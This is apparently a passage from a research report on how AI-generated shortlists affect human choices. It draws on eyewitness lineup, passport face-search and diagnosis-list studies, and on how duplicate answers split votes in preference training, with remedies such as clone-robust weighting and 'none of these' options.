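The case for hiding scores alone is weaker. Scores did not affect the fingerprint examiners. In the face-search experiment, ratings changed with the scores but identifications did not, and the candidates' positions could explain the change in ratings. In the study of single pairs, people who saw scores were less biased than people who saw only a verdict. Hiding scores also prevents people from seeing when the top candidate has a large lead, which Tom and colleagues found very informative.

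Viewing candidates one at a time makes it harder to skip the later ones, but people can't compare them side by side. That loss may be serious in best-of-n review, where a difference between two programs' outputs can reveal a fault that neither program would reveal alone. One compromise is for the developer to record a verdict on each program separately, then compare the acceptable ones side by side. None of these lineup studies tested this arrangement on programs or written answers, so it needs a trial before designers rely on it.

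Delaying the ranking lets choosers form a first judgement without its influence and still use it afterwards. AAAS recommends this for any information that examiners need but that could bias them if seen too early. Its main example is Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom FBI examiners wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. After finding an unusual similarity between Mayfield's fingerprint and the mark from the scene, they began to see details in the mark that were not there. Dutch examiners now have to finish analysing a mark before they see any candidate's print. Stewart and Kukucka suggest a similar rule for scores, in which the reviewer records a decision before seeing the score and then documents any change.

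A score shown after the examiner decides can help identify which decisions to recheck. Imagine 1,000 searches in which the top candidate's score leads by so much that 993 of the top candidates are true matches. If examiners wrongly exclude 7.5% of these matches, as in the FBI study, and correctly exclude the other seven candidates, about 74 of their 81 exclusions are wrong. Examiners probably miss fewer matches when the lead is large, because the prints tend to be clearer. But even with a miss rate of 1%, more than half of the exclusions would be wrong. Sending these exclusions to another examiner who does not know the first one's conclusion would take little time and could recover most of the missed matches.

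Mueller and colleagues' participants also judged each pair before seeing the software's output, and their results show two limits of delaying the output. Participants improved when they saw it, but they still overruled correct advice. Those who saw bare verdicts also soon became more willing to say "match" even before seeing the software's verdict on a pair. Delay can protect a judgement from the AI's opinion of the current case, but not from habits that people form over many cases.

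Designers can measure these effects on their own tasks by shuffling every list and showing the AI's original ranks beside the candidates to a random half of the choosers. If people without the ranks find the right answer less often when it is near the bottom of the list, they are skimming or stopping early. If showing the ranks changes people's picks, people are either treating rank as evidence or using it to decide where to look first. A record of which candidates each person opened, and for how long, would help distinguish these explanations.

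## Choosing how similar the candidates should be

Choosing from a list of almost identical candidates can be very different from choosing from an equally long list of candidates with little in common. In best-of-n review, a designer can control how similar the answers are by filtering them or by asking the model to try different approaches. In a face or fingerprint search, the algorithm largely determines the similarity, because it returns the candidates that most resemble the target. Most experiments on similarity have used police lineups, where officers choose the fillers.

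### Fillers that are too different or too alike

A witness who has forgotten the culprit's face can still work out whom to pick if they described a man with a beard and only the suspect has one. Making the other people in the lineup look almost identical to the suspect creates a different problem, because even a witness with an excellent memory can then identify the culprit only by luck.

*The effect of suspect-filler similarity on eyewitness identification decisions* (Fitzgerald, Price and colleagues, 2013) combined the results of earlier experiments. Witnesses were far more likely to pick the suspect, guilty or innocent, when the fillers (the lineup members known to be innocent) looked little like him. Witnesses picked fewer innocent suspects when similarity was high than when it was moderate, and there was no reliable difference in how often they picked guilty ones. High similarity therefore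 seems to help the police, who know that the fillers are innocent, but it may not help people choosing from an AI shortlist. The witnesses who did not pick the innocent suspect may have picked a filler instead, which on a shortlist would be another wrong choice.

*Lineup fairness* (Carlson, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tested more extreme similarity, using software to build faces that differed only in their eyes, nose or mouth. The researchers showed 100 students a face, then a lineup of six a minute later, and repeated this 18 times. When only one feature varied, students picked the right face from 65% of the lineups that contained it, and wrongly picked somebody from 72% of those that didn't. When all three features varied, the figures were 73% and 19%. Near-identical candidates therefore reduced accuracy mainly when the right one was missing.

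Police can choose fillers who fit the witness's description or fillers who look like the suspect. Matching fillers to the suspect may give them the features that would have identified the culprit. In another experiment, Carlson and colleagues showed 1,965 people a video of a man stealing a purse, then a lineup. People picked the thief from 57% of lineups when the fillers matched his description (a tall white man of 20 to 30 with short hair and stubble), but from only 38% when the fillers matched his photograph. When the thief was absent, people picked someone about equally often with either method (57% and 54%).

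That experiment had one thief and only one photograph-matched lineup that included him, so those five fillers may have been unusually good lookalikes. *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity* (McKinley and Peterson, 2023) cites two earlier experiments in which the methods did about equally well.

McKinley and Peterson also ran a preregistered experiment in which a computer program controlled how similar the fillers were to the suspect. The program located 68 points on each face in a collection of about 53,000 mugshots. For each suspect, it then chose five fillers of the same race, sex and age group from one of four levels of similarity, ranging from the five most similar people to the five least similar. The 406 participants each saw 24 lineups.

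| Fillers' similarity to the suspect | Picked the culprit when present | Picked the innocent suspect when culprit absent | Picked anyone when culprit absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 8% | 26% |
| Medium-low | 76% | 6% | 32% |
| Medium-high | 77% | 5% | 30% |
| Highest | 73% | 4% | 29% |

McKinley and Peterson predicted that people would be best at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones when the fillers were least similar. The ROC curves did not support this, and the area under the curve was largest for the most similar fillers. But when filler picks also count as errors, the least similar fillers did best on both measures.

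An AI could not reproduce that result, however. The least similar fillers probably made the suspect stand out, since innocent suspects received 30% of the wrong picks from these lineups instead of the one in six expected by chance. To build such a list, an AI would first have to identify which candidate to surround with poor alternatives. The other three levels of similarity differed little from one another.

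### Why shared features might help or hurt

According to the diagnostic-feature account, which John Wixted and Laura Mickes proposed in 2014, people who see several faces together notice what the faces share and give it less weight. If every man in the lineup has a beard, the beard can't show which one is guilty, so the witness concentrates on other features.

Carlson and colleagues give a numerical example in which the eyes, nose and mouth each contribute to the impression a face makes. Each of the culprit's features contributes 1 on average, with a variance of 1.5, and each of a stranger's contributes 0, with a variance of 1. If all three features differ, the culprit averages 3 and the stranger 0. Dividing that difference by the square root of the average variance gives a discriminability of 1.55. If the stranger has the culprit's eyes and nose, the stranger's average rises to 2 and discriminability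 falls to 0.48.

By the same arithmetic, a witness who ignored the eyes and nose and judged by the mouth alone would have a discriminability of 0.89. Ignoring the shared features recovers part of the loss, but the witness still has fewer useful clues than when all three features differ. This is why, on this account, fillers should match the description but otherwise look different from the suspect.

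The evidence for discounting comes mainly from comparisons of fair and unfair lineups. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* describes an experiment by Melissa Colloff and colleagues in which 8,925 people watched a crime by someone with a distinctive mark, such as a scar or a facial tattoo. Only the suspect had the mark in the unfair lineups, while in the fair ones the researchers covered it, blurred it or copied it onto every filler. People were better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones in the fair lineups, which is what we would expect if people stop relying on a mark that everyone has.

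A rival account, called filler siphoning, does not assume that people weigh features differently. Fillers draw picks that would otherwise go to the suspect, and they draw more from an innocent suspect than from a guilty one, because a guilty suspect matches the witness's memory better. Wetmore and colleagues simulated this and found that siphoning could make lineups better than showing the suspect alone, but by less than real experiments have shown. Adding fillers raised the curve only when the innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers did.

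Siphoning is useless in AI shortlists because it only moves a wrong pick from one wrong candidate to another. Discounting could still help if it leads people to look for real differences.

Yang and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse similarity with fairness. In their model, a lineup is fair if an innocent suspect and the fillers make equally strong impressions on average. Similarity is the correlation, ρ, between those impressions. When it is high, a witness who finds one face familiar tends to find the others familiar too. A lineup can have either property without the other. An AI shortlist is similarly unfair if one answer stands out for a reason unrelated to its correctness, such as being the only one with headings.

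Correlation makes it easier to pick the best candidate, because the part of the impression that all candidates share cancels out in a comparison. If everything else stays the same, the chooser's effective discriminability becomes

d′ / √(1 − ρ)

For a chooser with a d′ of 1.5, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.5 raises the chance of picking the right candidate out of two from 85.6% to 93.3%. But as Yang and colleagues note, similar candidates also tend to have closer averages, which lowers d′. In this example, the advantage disappears if d′ falls to 1.06.

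Even then, similarity can lead to more wrong picks when the right candidate is missing. Suppose d′ fell to 1.06 because the wrong candidates made stronger impressions, while the chooser's threshold stayed at 1.5. The chooser would wrongly pick somebody from 42% of six-candidate lists without the answer, compared with 34% if the candidates were unrelated and d′ were 1.5. This may explain why the near-identical faces in the Carlson experiment caused so many wrong picks.

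Pennekamp and colleagues looked for discounting in people's eye movements. In some lineups, they edited the target's eyes, nose or mouth onto all six faces. In the control lineups, they cut out one of each person's own features and pasted it back, to control for any effect of the editing itself. If people discount shared features by looking away from them, they should have spent less time looking at the copied feature, and those who did so should have been more accurate. The study found neither effect, and the data were about four times as likely if looking less at the feature was unrelated to accuracy as if the two were related.

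People were nevertheless more accurate when the faces shared a feature, with odds of a correct pick about 1.8 times as high. This is surprising, because copying the target's nose onto every face removes a clue. Pennekamp and colleagues suggest that the nose may look most natural on the face it came from, which would make the target stand out. If so, the improvement depends on building the lineup around the right answer. People may also discount features in memory without moving their eyes, so the study weakens only one version of the account.

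### Close non-matches in search lists

A close non-match is a wrong candidate who closely resembles the right one. An officer who chooses five fillers by description is unlikely to pick one by chance, but a search algorithm selects for resemblance. Suppose one person in 100,000 resembles the target closely enough to fool a careful reviewer. The chance that five randomly chosen people include such a person is about 1 in 20,000. A database of 12 million people would contain about 120 such people, and a good algorithm would put them near the top of the list.

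Wrong candidates therefore become harder to reject as a database grows, even if the software and the length of the list stay the same. They may also be harder to reject for some groups than for others. McKinley and Peterson used a collection with 11,248 Black men in their thirties but only 279 Black women in their forties, so the program could probably find closer lookalikes for the men. The results of their experiment, however, were broadly similar across combinations of race and sex.

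The problem may be worse in real searches than it was with the experiment's most similar fillers. When the culprit was absent, the program chose fillers who resembled a randomly selected innocent suspect, so they didn't necessarily look like the person the participants remembered. In a real search, every candidate is listed because they resemble the target. The near-identical faces in the Carlson experiment are closer to a real search in this respect, although they were more alike than real people usually are.

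It is better to give the reviewer evidence that the algorithm did not use than to remove the lookalikes. The right candidate is usually one of them, so removing them would not help. If software ranks faces by their overall proportions, the top candidates will all have similar proportions, and checking proportions again will do little to separate them. A scar, the shape of an ear or a date of birth may be more useful. Similarly, if an AI has filtered programs by whether they pass a set of tests, a developer should compare the remaining programs on new inputs where their outputs differ.

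### Copies and Luce's choice rule

Language models often produce the same answer several times in slightly different words. To see how copies affect people's choices, it helps to start with a simple rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option i has a positive value v, and the probability of choosing it from a set S is its share of the total:

P(i from S) = vᵢ / (sum of v over all options in S)

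The rule implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If people choose A twice as often as B when those are the only options, they must still choose A twice as often when C is added.

Copies break this rule. In the standard example, a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's rule, all three options have the same value, so the probability of driving falls from one half to one third. But a commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The ratio of car to red bus would change from 1:1 to 2:1, which IIA forbids.

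*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how near-identical candidates can split votes on text. Suppose that 60% of labellers favour answer A and 40% favour answer B. If the list shows A in two near-identical wordings, each wording gets 30% of the votes and B wins with 40%, although most labellers prefer either wording of A to B. With c equally good wordings of A and one of B, B comes first unless A's share of supporters exceeds c/(c + 1). A therefore needs more than two-thirds support with two wordings, and more than three-quarters with three.

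A developer choosing a program for personal use doesn't have this problem, because either copy will do. Identical wrong programs are also no more likely to mislead the developer than a single copy, since they all make the same impression. But copies take up space in the list and time to read. A list of eight programs with only five distinct solutions has an effective size of at most five, and the other three places could have held a correct program.

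### Copies in preference training

Xu and colleagues tested vote splitting with a single question, whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. One set of training examples paired a short answer from GPT-3.5 with a more informative one from GPT-4. Another set offered one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate human labellers, who picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats.

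A reward model, which learns to score answers from labellers' choices, predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time after training on pairs, but did worse than chance after training on sets of four. Each set contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer. Labellers chose a GPT-4 answer 70% of the time, but those choices were split three ways, so each GPT-4 answer received about 23% and the GPT-3.5 answer received 30%. A model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore gives the GPT-3.5 answer the higher score.

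The problem gets worse as a model gets better at writing what most people want, because more of its answers then split the same votes. Xu and colleagues prove when training will favour the less popular kind of answer in a simplified setting with two kinds. If the model writes the more popular kind 80% of the time and each list has four answers, this happens whenever fewer than about 66% of labellers prefer the more popular kind.

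Showing only two answers at a time prevents this kind of vote splitting, but copies can still change the result. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard training on pairs behaves like a Borda count, a voting method that here amounts to scoring each option by its average win rate against the others. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, and B wins 57.5%. If the model then produces a second version of C, A's average stays at 60% but B's rises to 63.3%, because B has another weak opponent. B now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

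In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward training has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. They illustrate it with descriptions of Paris that focus on food, art or romance, again using a language model in place of human labellers. Adding near-copies to the training data changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art.

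To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer. An answer with a near-copy shares its weight with the copy, so adding copies hardly changes the group's total influence. With these weights, rewards in the Paris example stayed roughly the same. The example was designed to show the problem, and they say it provides no evidence of how common copies are in practice.

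Another remedy is to have labellers rank the answers, then count the rankings by instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. In the 30–30–40 example, one wording of A drops out, its supporters' votes move to the other wording, and A wins by 60 to 40. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tested voting methods on real rankings from sources including figure skating, and found instant runoff much less sensitive to near-copies than a Borda count or counting first choices alone. But ranking every answer takes labellers longer than picking one.

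### Decoys

A near-copy that is clearly worse than the original can have the opposite effect and attract people to the original. Suppose program A is fast but uses a lot of memory, while program B is slower but uses little. Adding a third program that uses as much memory as A but runs more slowly gives people an easy reason to favour A, although it has no bearing on whether A is better than B. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and they call the inferior program a decoy.

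Luce's rule cannot produce this effect, because adding an option always lowers every other option's share. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible model in which an option's value can depend on what else is on the list. A decoy raises the value of the option it resembles, while a similar option of comparable quality lowers it. The paper also describes a compromise effect, in which people become more likely to choose a middle option when the list has extremes on either side.

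The attraction effect appears mainly when every quality of a product is given as a number. The marketing researchers Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin argued in 2014 that it doesn't usually occur when people try the product themselves or when a picture shows even one of its qualities. This evidence suggests that decoys are a greater risk when a list shows programs by running time and memory use than when people read whole essays. A designer can check for the effect by removing the suspected decoy from the list shown to half the choosers and comparing how often each half picks A over B.

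### Removing duplicates and keeping rivals

Two candidates are duplicates if the difference between them could not make one right and the other wrong. Their wording is a poor guide to whether they are duplicates. Two programs can share almost no code and always give the same output, while two medical answers can be identical except that one recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other 50. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that software can often merge exact copies before training, and that answers with small differences are harder to handle.

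The best way to test whether two candidates are the same depends on the task. For sums, software can compare the final results. For programs, it can run them on many inputs, including unusual ones, and group the programs whose outputs always match. For essays and other open-ended answers, it can measure how close their meanings are, but a measure that treats two answers as the same despite a changed adjective may also do so despite a missing "not". The software should therefore also check for differences in numbers, negations and recommendations, and keep the answers separate if it finds any.

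Several photographs of one person in a face search are duplicates, but they may still help the reviewer, so the list should group them under one entry instead of deleting them. People who look alike should keep separate entries. Grouping also suits duplicate written answers, with one version shown and the others available with a click. The freed places should go to the next distinct candidates, if any are worth showing.

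When two candidates are nearly identical but one could be right and the other wrong, the list should show both and highlight the difference. Finding a changed digit in two pages of text tests the chooser's patience and tells the designer little about their judgement. With the difference highlighted, the chooser can spend that time deciding which version is correct.

Merging can also remove right answers, so a designer should measure coverage before and after merging on cases with known answers. Suppose coverage starts at 75%. If the freed places bring in the right answer in another 5% of cases, but merging wrongly discards it in 2%, coverage rises to 78%. If those figures were reversed, coverage would fall to 72%, and the test for duplicates would need to be stricter.

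The software should also record how many copies it merged, because a model that keeps reaching the same answer may be more likely to be right. Choosers needn't see that number. It could anchor them as a score might, and the most common answer can be wrong, as in the example with options J and A at the start. If labellers have already voted on a list with duplicates, adding together the votes for matching answers turns a 30%, 30% and 40% split back into 60% and 40%.

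## Lists that do not contain the right answer

Even a very good AI sometimes leaves the right answer off its list, and sometimes there is no right answer to find, as when a passport applicant has never applied under another name. The chooser should then reject the whole list, but people often pick something from it. Designers can reduce these wrong picks, though most ways of doing so also prevent some correct ones.

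### Why people pick anyway

When a list does not contain the right answer, its strongest candidate can look almost as good as the right answer usually does. On the scale used earlier, where wrong candidates average 0, the strongest of eight wrong candidates averages 1.42. The right answer averages 1.5 for a chooser with a d′ of 1.5.

People may also compare the candidates with each other instead of with what they are looking for. Colloff, Wade and Strange describe Gary Wells's long-standing explanation that witnesses tend to pick whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit, much as a student picks the most likely option on a multiple-choice test. This works for the student because one of the options is always right, but a lineup may not include the culprit.

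Another reason is that people assume a search has found something. In *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model*, people guessed more often when they expected culprits to be in the lineups. This is sensible if the expectation is accurate. Suppose a reviewer can rule out seven of eight candidates, and the eighth resembles the target to a degree that is 100 times as likely in a right candidate as in a wrong one. If 95% of lists contain the right candidate, the chance that the eighth is right is 99.6%. If half of them do, the chance is 93%. If only one list in 400 does, it is 3%. A reviewer who doesn't know how often lists contain the right candidate therefore can't know how strong a resemblance to require.

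### Warnings and a "none of these" option

The usual remedy in police lineups is to warn witnesses that the culprit may not be there. Wells, Small and colleagues recommended this on behalf of a subcommittee that the American Psychology/Law Society helped appoint in 1996. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine ran an early test of the warning, which *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* reanalyses. They had 100 students watch a man damage equipment during a demonstration and later look for him in a live lineup of five. Some students read instructions that implied he was there and gave them five numbers to choose from, with no obvious way to reject the lineup. Others read that he might be absent and could circle 0. When he was absent, 17 of 22 students in the first group picked somebody, compared with 9 of 27 in the second. When he was present, the warning did not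 noticeably reduce correct picks (21 of 28 without it, 19 of 23 with it). Because the warning and the explicit option came together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Larger samples show that the warning also slightly reduces correct picks. A 2013 meta-analysis by Steblay, summarized in the slides *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, combined 16 experiments with 3,200 participants. When the culprit was absent from the lineup, the warning cut wrong picks from 70% to 43%, but when the culprit was present, correct picks fell from 59% to 54%. A longer warning may not improve on this. In an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues with 995 students, a warning which added that clearing an innocent person is just as important as finding the culprit worked no better than the short one.

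A stronger warning has a larger drawback. In *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*, Therre, Bell and colleagues (2024) used the hooligan videos described earlier. They told some participants that the culprit was "unlikely" to be in the lineup and that they should choose only if very certain. They told others only that he might be absent. The stronger warning reduced guessing but did not significantly change how often people detected the culprit. This fits Mickes et al.'s (2017) view that instructions mainly shift the response criterion.

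Two other methods seem to do better than extra caution would. In one study, 204 children tried to identify a man they had seen at a fire station. If he wasn't among the photographs, some could point to a card showing a silhouette with a question mark, while the others had to say he wasn't there. In the other study, older adults first practised by looking for the Queen of England in six photographs of famous women, none of them the Queen. They then heard a reminder that not all lineups include the culprit. In both studies, the comparison groups had also heard that the culprit might be absent.

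| Change to the procedure | Correct picks, culprit present | Wrong picks, culprit present | Wrong picks, culprit absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a warning (16 experiments) | 59% → 54% | 26% → 15% | 70% → 43% |
| Strengthening the warning, six faces | 36% → 29% | 25% → 19% | 47% → 30% |
| "Nobody" card for children | 68% → 65% | 15% → 21% | 70% → 16% |
| Practice lineup for older adults | 40% → 48% | 40% → 42% | 86% → 28% |

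The results in the last two rows come from small samples of groups who find it especially hard to reject a lineup. Still, both methods are easy to try on an AI shortlist. A designer could make "none of these" a card the same size as the candidates, instead of a small link below them, and start each session with a list that obviously lacks the answer.

Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on coverage and on how much harm a wrong pick does. Suppose that rejecting a list does neither harm nor good. Based on the rates in the first row, the ordinary warning is worthwhile at 90% coverage if a wrong pick does more than about a third as much harm as a correct pick does good. Strengthening the warning is worthwhile only if a wrong pick does nearly as much harm as a correct pick does good. Telling choosers that the answer is unlikely to be on the list would also mislead them when it usually is.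 In the Therre experiments, culprits were in half of the lineups. A better warning would state the coverage that the designer has measured.

A shorter list can offset some of the lost accuracy. In the same experiment, people shown three faces with the stronger warning picked the culprit 43% of the time when he was present and wrongly picked someone 33% of the time when he was absent. With six faces and the ordinary warning, the figures were 36% and 47%. Cutting an AI shortlist from six options to three would make it less likely to include the right answer, so the gain would be smaller.

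### Passport officers and lists of lookalikes

For their passport experiments, White and colleagues had face recognition software search more than a million photographs and return the eight that most closely matched each applicant. On half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the faces and asked people to find the applicant or say that nobody matched.

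In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. The second experiment compared untrained participants with passport staff and allowed 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
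| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The examiners did better because they made fewer wrong picks, both when the applicant was on the list and when nobody matched. They were just as likely as everyone else to reject a list that contained the applicant. With only seven examiners, the size of their lead is uncertain, and the study can't show whether it came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability. Experience alone doesn't seem to have been enough, since accuracy was unrelated to years of employment in both groups of staff. Individual staff scored from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on lists like these.

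In an earlier experiment with lists of ten faces, people made errors on only about 30% of lists, but the matching photographs were taken minutes apart. The adults' passport photographs were taken almost ten years apart, which makes a match harder to recognize. Ageing can't explain the wrong picks from lists that had no match, which White and colleagues attribute to the closer lookalikes in a huge database.

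These results date from 2015, and the software has improved since. In a 2014 benchmark, the system they used put the right person in the top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots. By 2023, Idemia's software had reached the 99.88% mentioned earlier. But better matching cannot put the right face on an honest applicant's list, because there is none to find. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. If every fraudster has an earlier photograph on file, finding 99.88% of those photographs instead of 90% raises the share of lists that contain a match only from 0.23% to 0.25%. For the other lists, better software can help by returning no candidates when none scores highly enough.

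When matches are this rare, officers may also start to miss them. White and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people were worse at detecting false photo-IDs when only 10% were false. They suggest adding known matches to the lists to measure how many the officers find. A warning that the applicant is probably absent would be accurate in this job, but it could lead officers to miss more matches.

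### Physicians and diagnosis lists

A physician who sees a list without the right diagnosis can still name another one. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested this with 22 physicians and 16 written cases based on real patients. For each case, all the physicians read a medical history that an AI system had collected, and half of them also saw the system's ten most likely diagnoses. By design, half of the lists lacked the right diagnosis. The physicians had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and their answer counted as correct if any of them was right.

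Overall accuracy was almost the same with the list (57.4%) as without it (56.3%). When the list contained the right diagnosis, accuracy was 84% with the list and about 73% without. When the right diagnosis was missing, accuracy was 30.7% with the list and 38.6% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if both are real, this list would improve overall accuracy if it contained the right diagnosis in more than roughly 40% of cases. The study was too small to rule out an overall gain of 12 percentage points or a loss of 10.

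Physicians who saw the AI's list wrote only wrong diagnoses from it in 14.8% of their answers. The rate was 25% for interns and 9.4% for fully trained physicians. The list did not cause all of these errors, because physicians often think of the same wrong diagnoses unaided. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that 70.2% of the diagnoses physicians wrote matched the AI's list when they could see it and 55.1% matched when they could not, so the list changed about 15% of diagnoses. Interns may have adopted more of the list's errors because most of them read it first, while most of the more experienced physicians said they formed their own diagnoses before checking it.

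Harada and colleagues used a system that predates today's language models. The closest evidence on language-model answers comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that accuracy dropped on questions the model got wrong. Missing answers explain only part of that drop.

### Capping counterfactual harm

A list can improve average accuracy and still cause errors that people would not have made on their own. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and measures it as the share of cases in which a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the list.

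Nobody can observe this directly. But suppose that people must choose from the list and, as in the earlier search for the best threshold, that extra wrong options never help them. Harm then occurs only when the person would have been right alone and the right answer is missing. A designer can estimate how often this happens from people's unaided answers, without showing anyone a list:

1. Collect n cases with known answers and record what a person answers alone in each.
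2. For each threshold the AI could use, count the cases, k, in which the person was right but the list would leave out the right answer.
3. Allow only thresholds for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the chosen cap.

With 199 cases, a 5% cap allows up to nine such cases and a 1% cap allows one. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the next, unseen case. The cap holds only on average, like the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, so it doesn't protect any particular person or group.

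Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the distorted photographs from the earlier prediction-set study. Every threshold that removed any options caused some harm, and a 1% cap on harm ruled out the most accurate threshold. Staying under the cap means showing longer lists, from which people usually choose less accurately.

The assumption about extra wrong options cannot be tested here either. A weaker version, which can be tested, is only that people are at least as accurate on average with a shorter list, provided it still contains the right answer. Under that version, harm could be as high as the original estimate plus the share of cases in which the person was wrong without the list but the list would have contained the right answer. If people are wrong without the list in a quarter of cases and the list usually contains the right answer, this upper limit is too high to be much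 use.

Whether a cap on the errors that lists cause justifies the loss of accuracy depends on whether causing an error is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose people are right in 760 of 1,000 cases alone and 900 with short lists, but 20 of their 100 errors with those lists are new, meaning they would have been right alone. If longer lists halve the new errors but reduce the correct answers to 870, the cap prevents 10 new errors but leaves 40 more of the old ones uncorrected. Straitouri and colleagues appeal to the medical principle of doing no harm, but a patient whom the short lists would have saved from a wrong diagnosis could reasonably object. The case for a cap is stronger where the same people would repeatedly bear the new errors, or where a new error is more serious than the ones the list corrects.

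Letting people answer from outside the list does not remove the harm. Physicians in the Harada trial could write any diagnosis, but when the list omitted the right one, those who had the list seemed to do about eight percentage points worse than those who didn't. If that difference is real, the list caused errors in at least 8% of their answers in those cases, and in more if it also helped them get some right.

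### Withholding doubtful predictions

If wrong suggestions mislead people, an AI could withhold those that are likely to be wrong, an approach researchers call selective prediction. They often estimate its benefit by assuming that a person who gets no suggestion will do as well as someone working without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

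Each clinician chose treatments for nine hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, working from written cases. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition, while a second group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of some scores. Jabbour and colleagues checked the AI's predictions against the true diagnoses and chose to withhold every wrong one from the second group, along with a few correct ones that made up about 11% of those withheld. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions they marked for withholding.

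| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions in every case, so listing a condition whose prediction was withheld is not enough to prevent the extra missed treatments.

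Fatigue could also explain some of the rise in missed treatments, since the cases without AI always came first. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and only 2 points among those who had, which suggests practice may help. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

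A real AI would do worse at choosing which predictions to withhold, because it would have to choose without the correct answers. Removing a doubtful candidate from a shortlist can also make people less likely to consider it. Here, where missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one, it could be safer to show the candidate marked as uncertain, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test that.

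### When to offer "none of these"

The lineup results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that people were more accurate when they had to choose from a prediction set. The results differ largely because the two tasks score rejections differently. Rejecting a lineup that doesn't include the culprit is itself correct, whereas rejecting the prediction set helped only if the person then named the right label. If a rejection scores no better than a wrong pick and the person can't then give another answer, a "none" option can only reduce the score.

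Suppose instead that a wrong pick does harm and a rejection does not. A chooser with a d′ of 1.5 sees six candidates and can reject the list if none exceeds a threshold of 1.5. When the answer is on the list, allowing rejection lowers correct picks from 61% to 45% and wrong picks from 39% to 20%. When the answer is missing, wrong picks fall from 100% to 34%. At 50% coverage, allowing rejection is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong pick is more than a fifth of the benefit of a correct one. At 95% coverage, the harm must be nearly three-quarters of the benefit. A chooser who knew that coverage was 95% could use a lower threshold and lose fewer correct picks.

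Rejecting every option on a list is more useful when someone can act on the rejection. A developer who rejects five programs can ask for another batch, try a different model or write the program, so wrongly rejecting a good one may waste only a few minutes, whereas installing a faulty one could waste days. Best-of-n review should therefore usually have a "none" option, and a passport search can't work without one. Requiring a pick is probably better for labelling photographs when the list contains the right label 98% of the time and nobody will look at rejected photographs again.

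A designer can check the choice by giving half of the choosers the option and comparing the results, using cases in which the AI missed the answer. Deleting the right candidate from ordinary lists is simpler, but those cases may be too easy, because the candidates left on a list where the AI found the answer may be less convincing than the ones it returns when it misses the answer.

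## Collecting preference labels and best-of-n picks

How much developers learn from a preference label depends on how they ask the question and the order in which people see the answers. If an AI filtered the answers first, it also depends on which ones it kept.

### What each format records

Four answers make six possible pairs. The table shows how many of those pairs each format ranks and how many answers a labeller has to read.

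| Format | Answers to read | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one pair | 2 | 1 |
| Compare every pair, one at a time | 12 | 6 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 3 |
| Pick the best and worst of four | 4 | 5 |
| Rank all four | 4 | 6 |
| Rate each answer separately | 4 | Up to 6, since equal ratings settle nothing |

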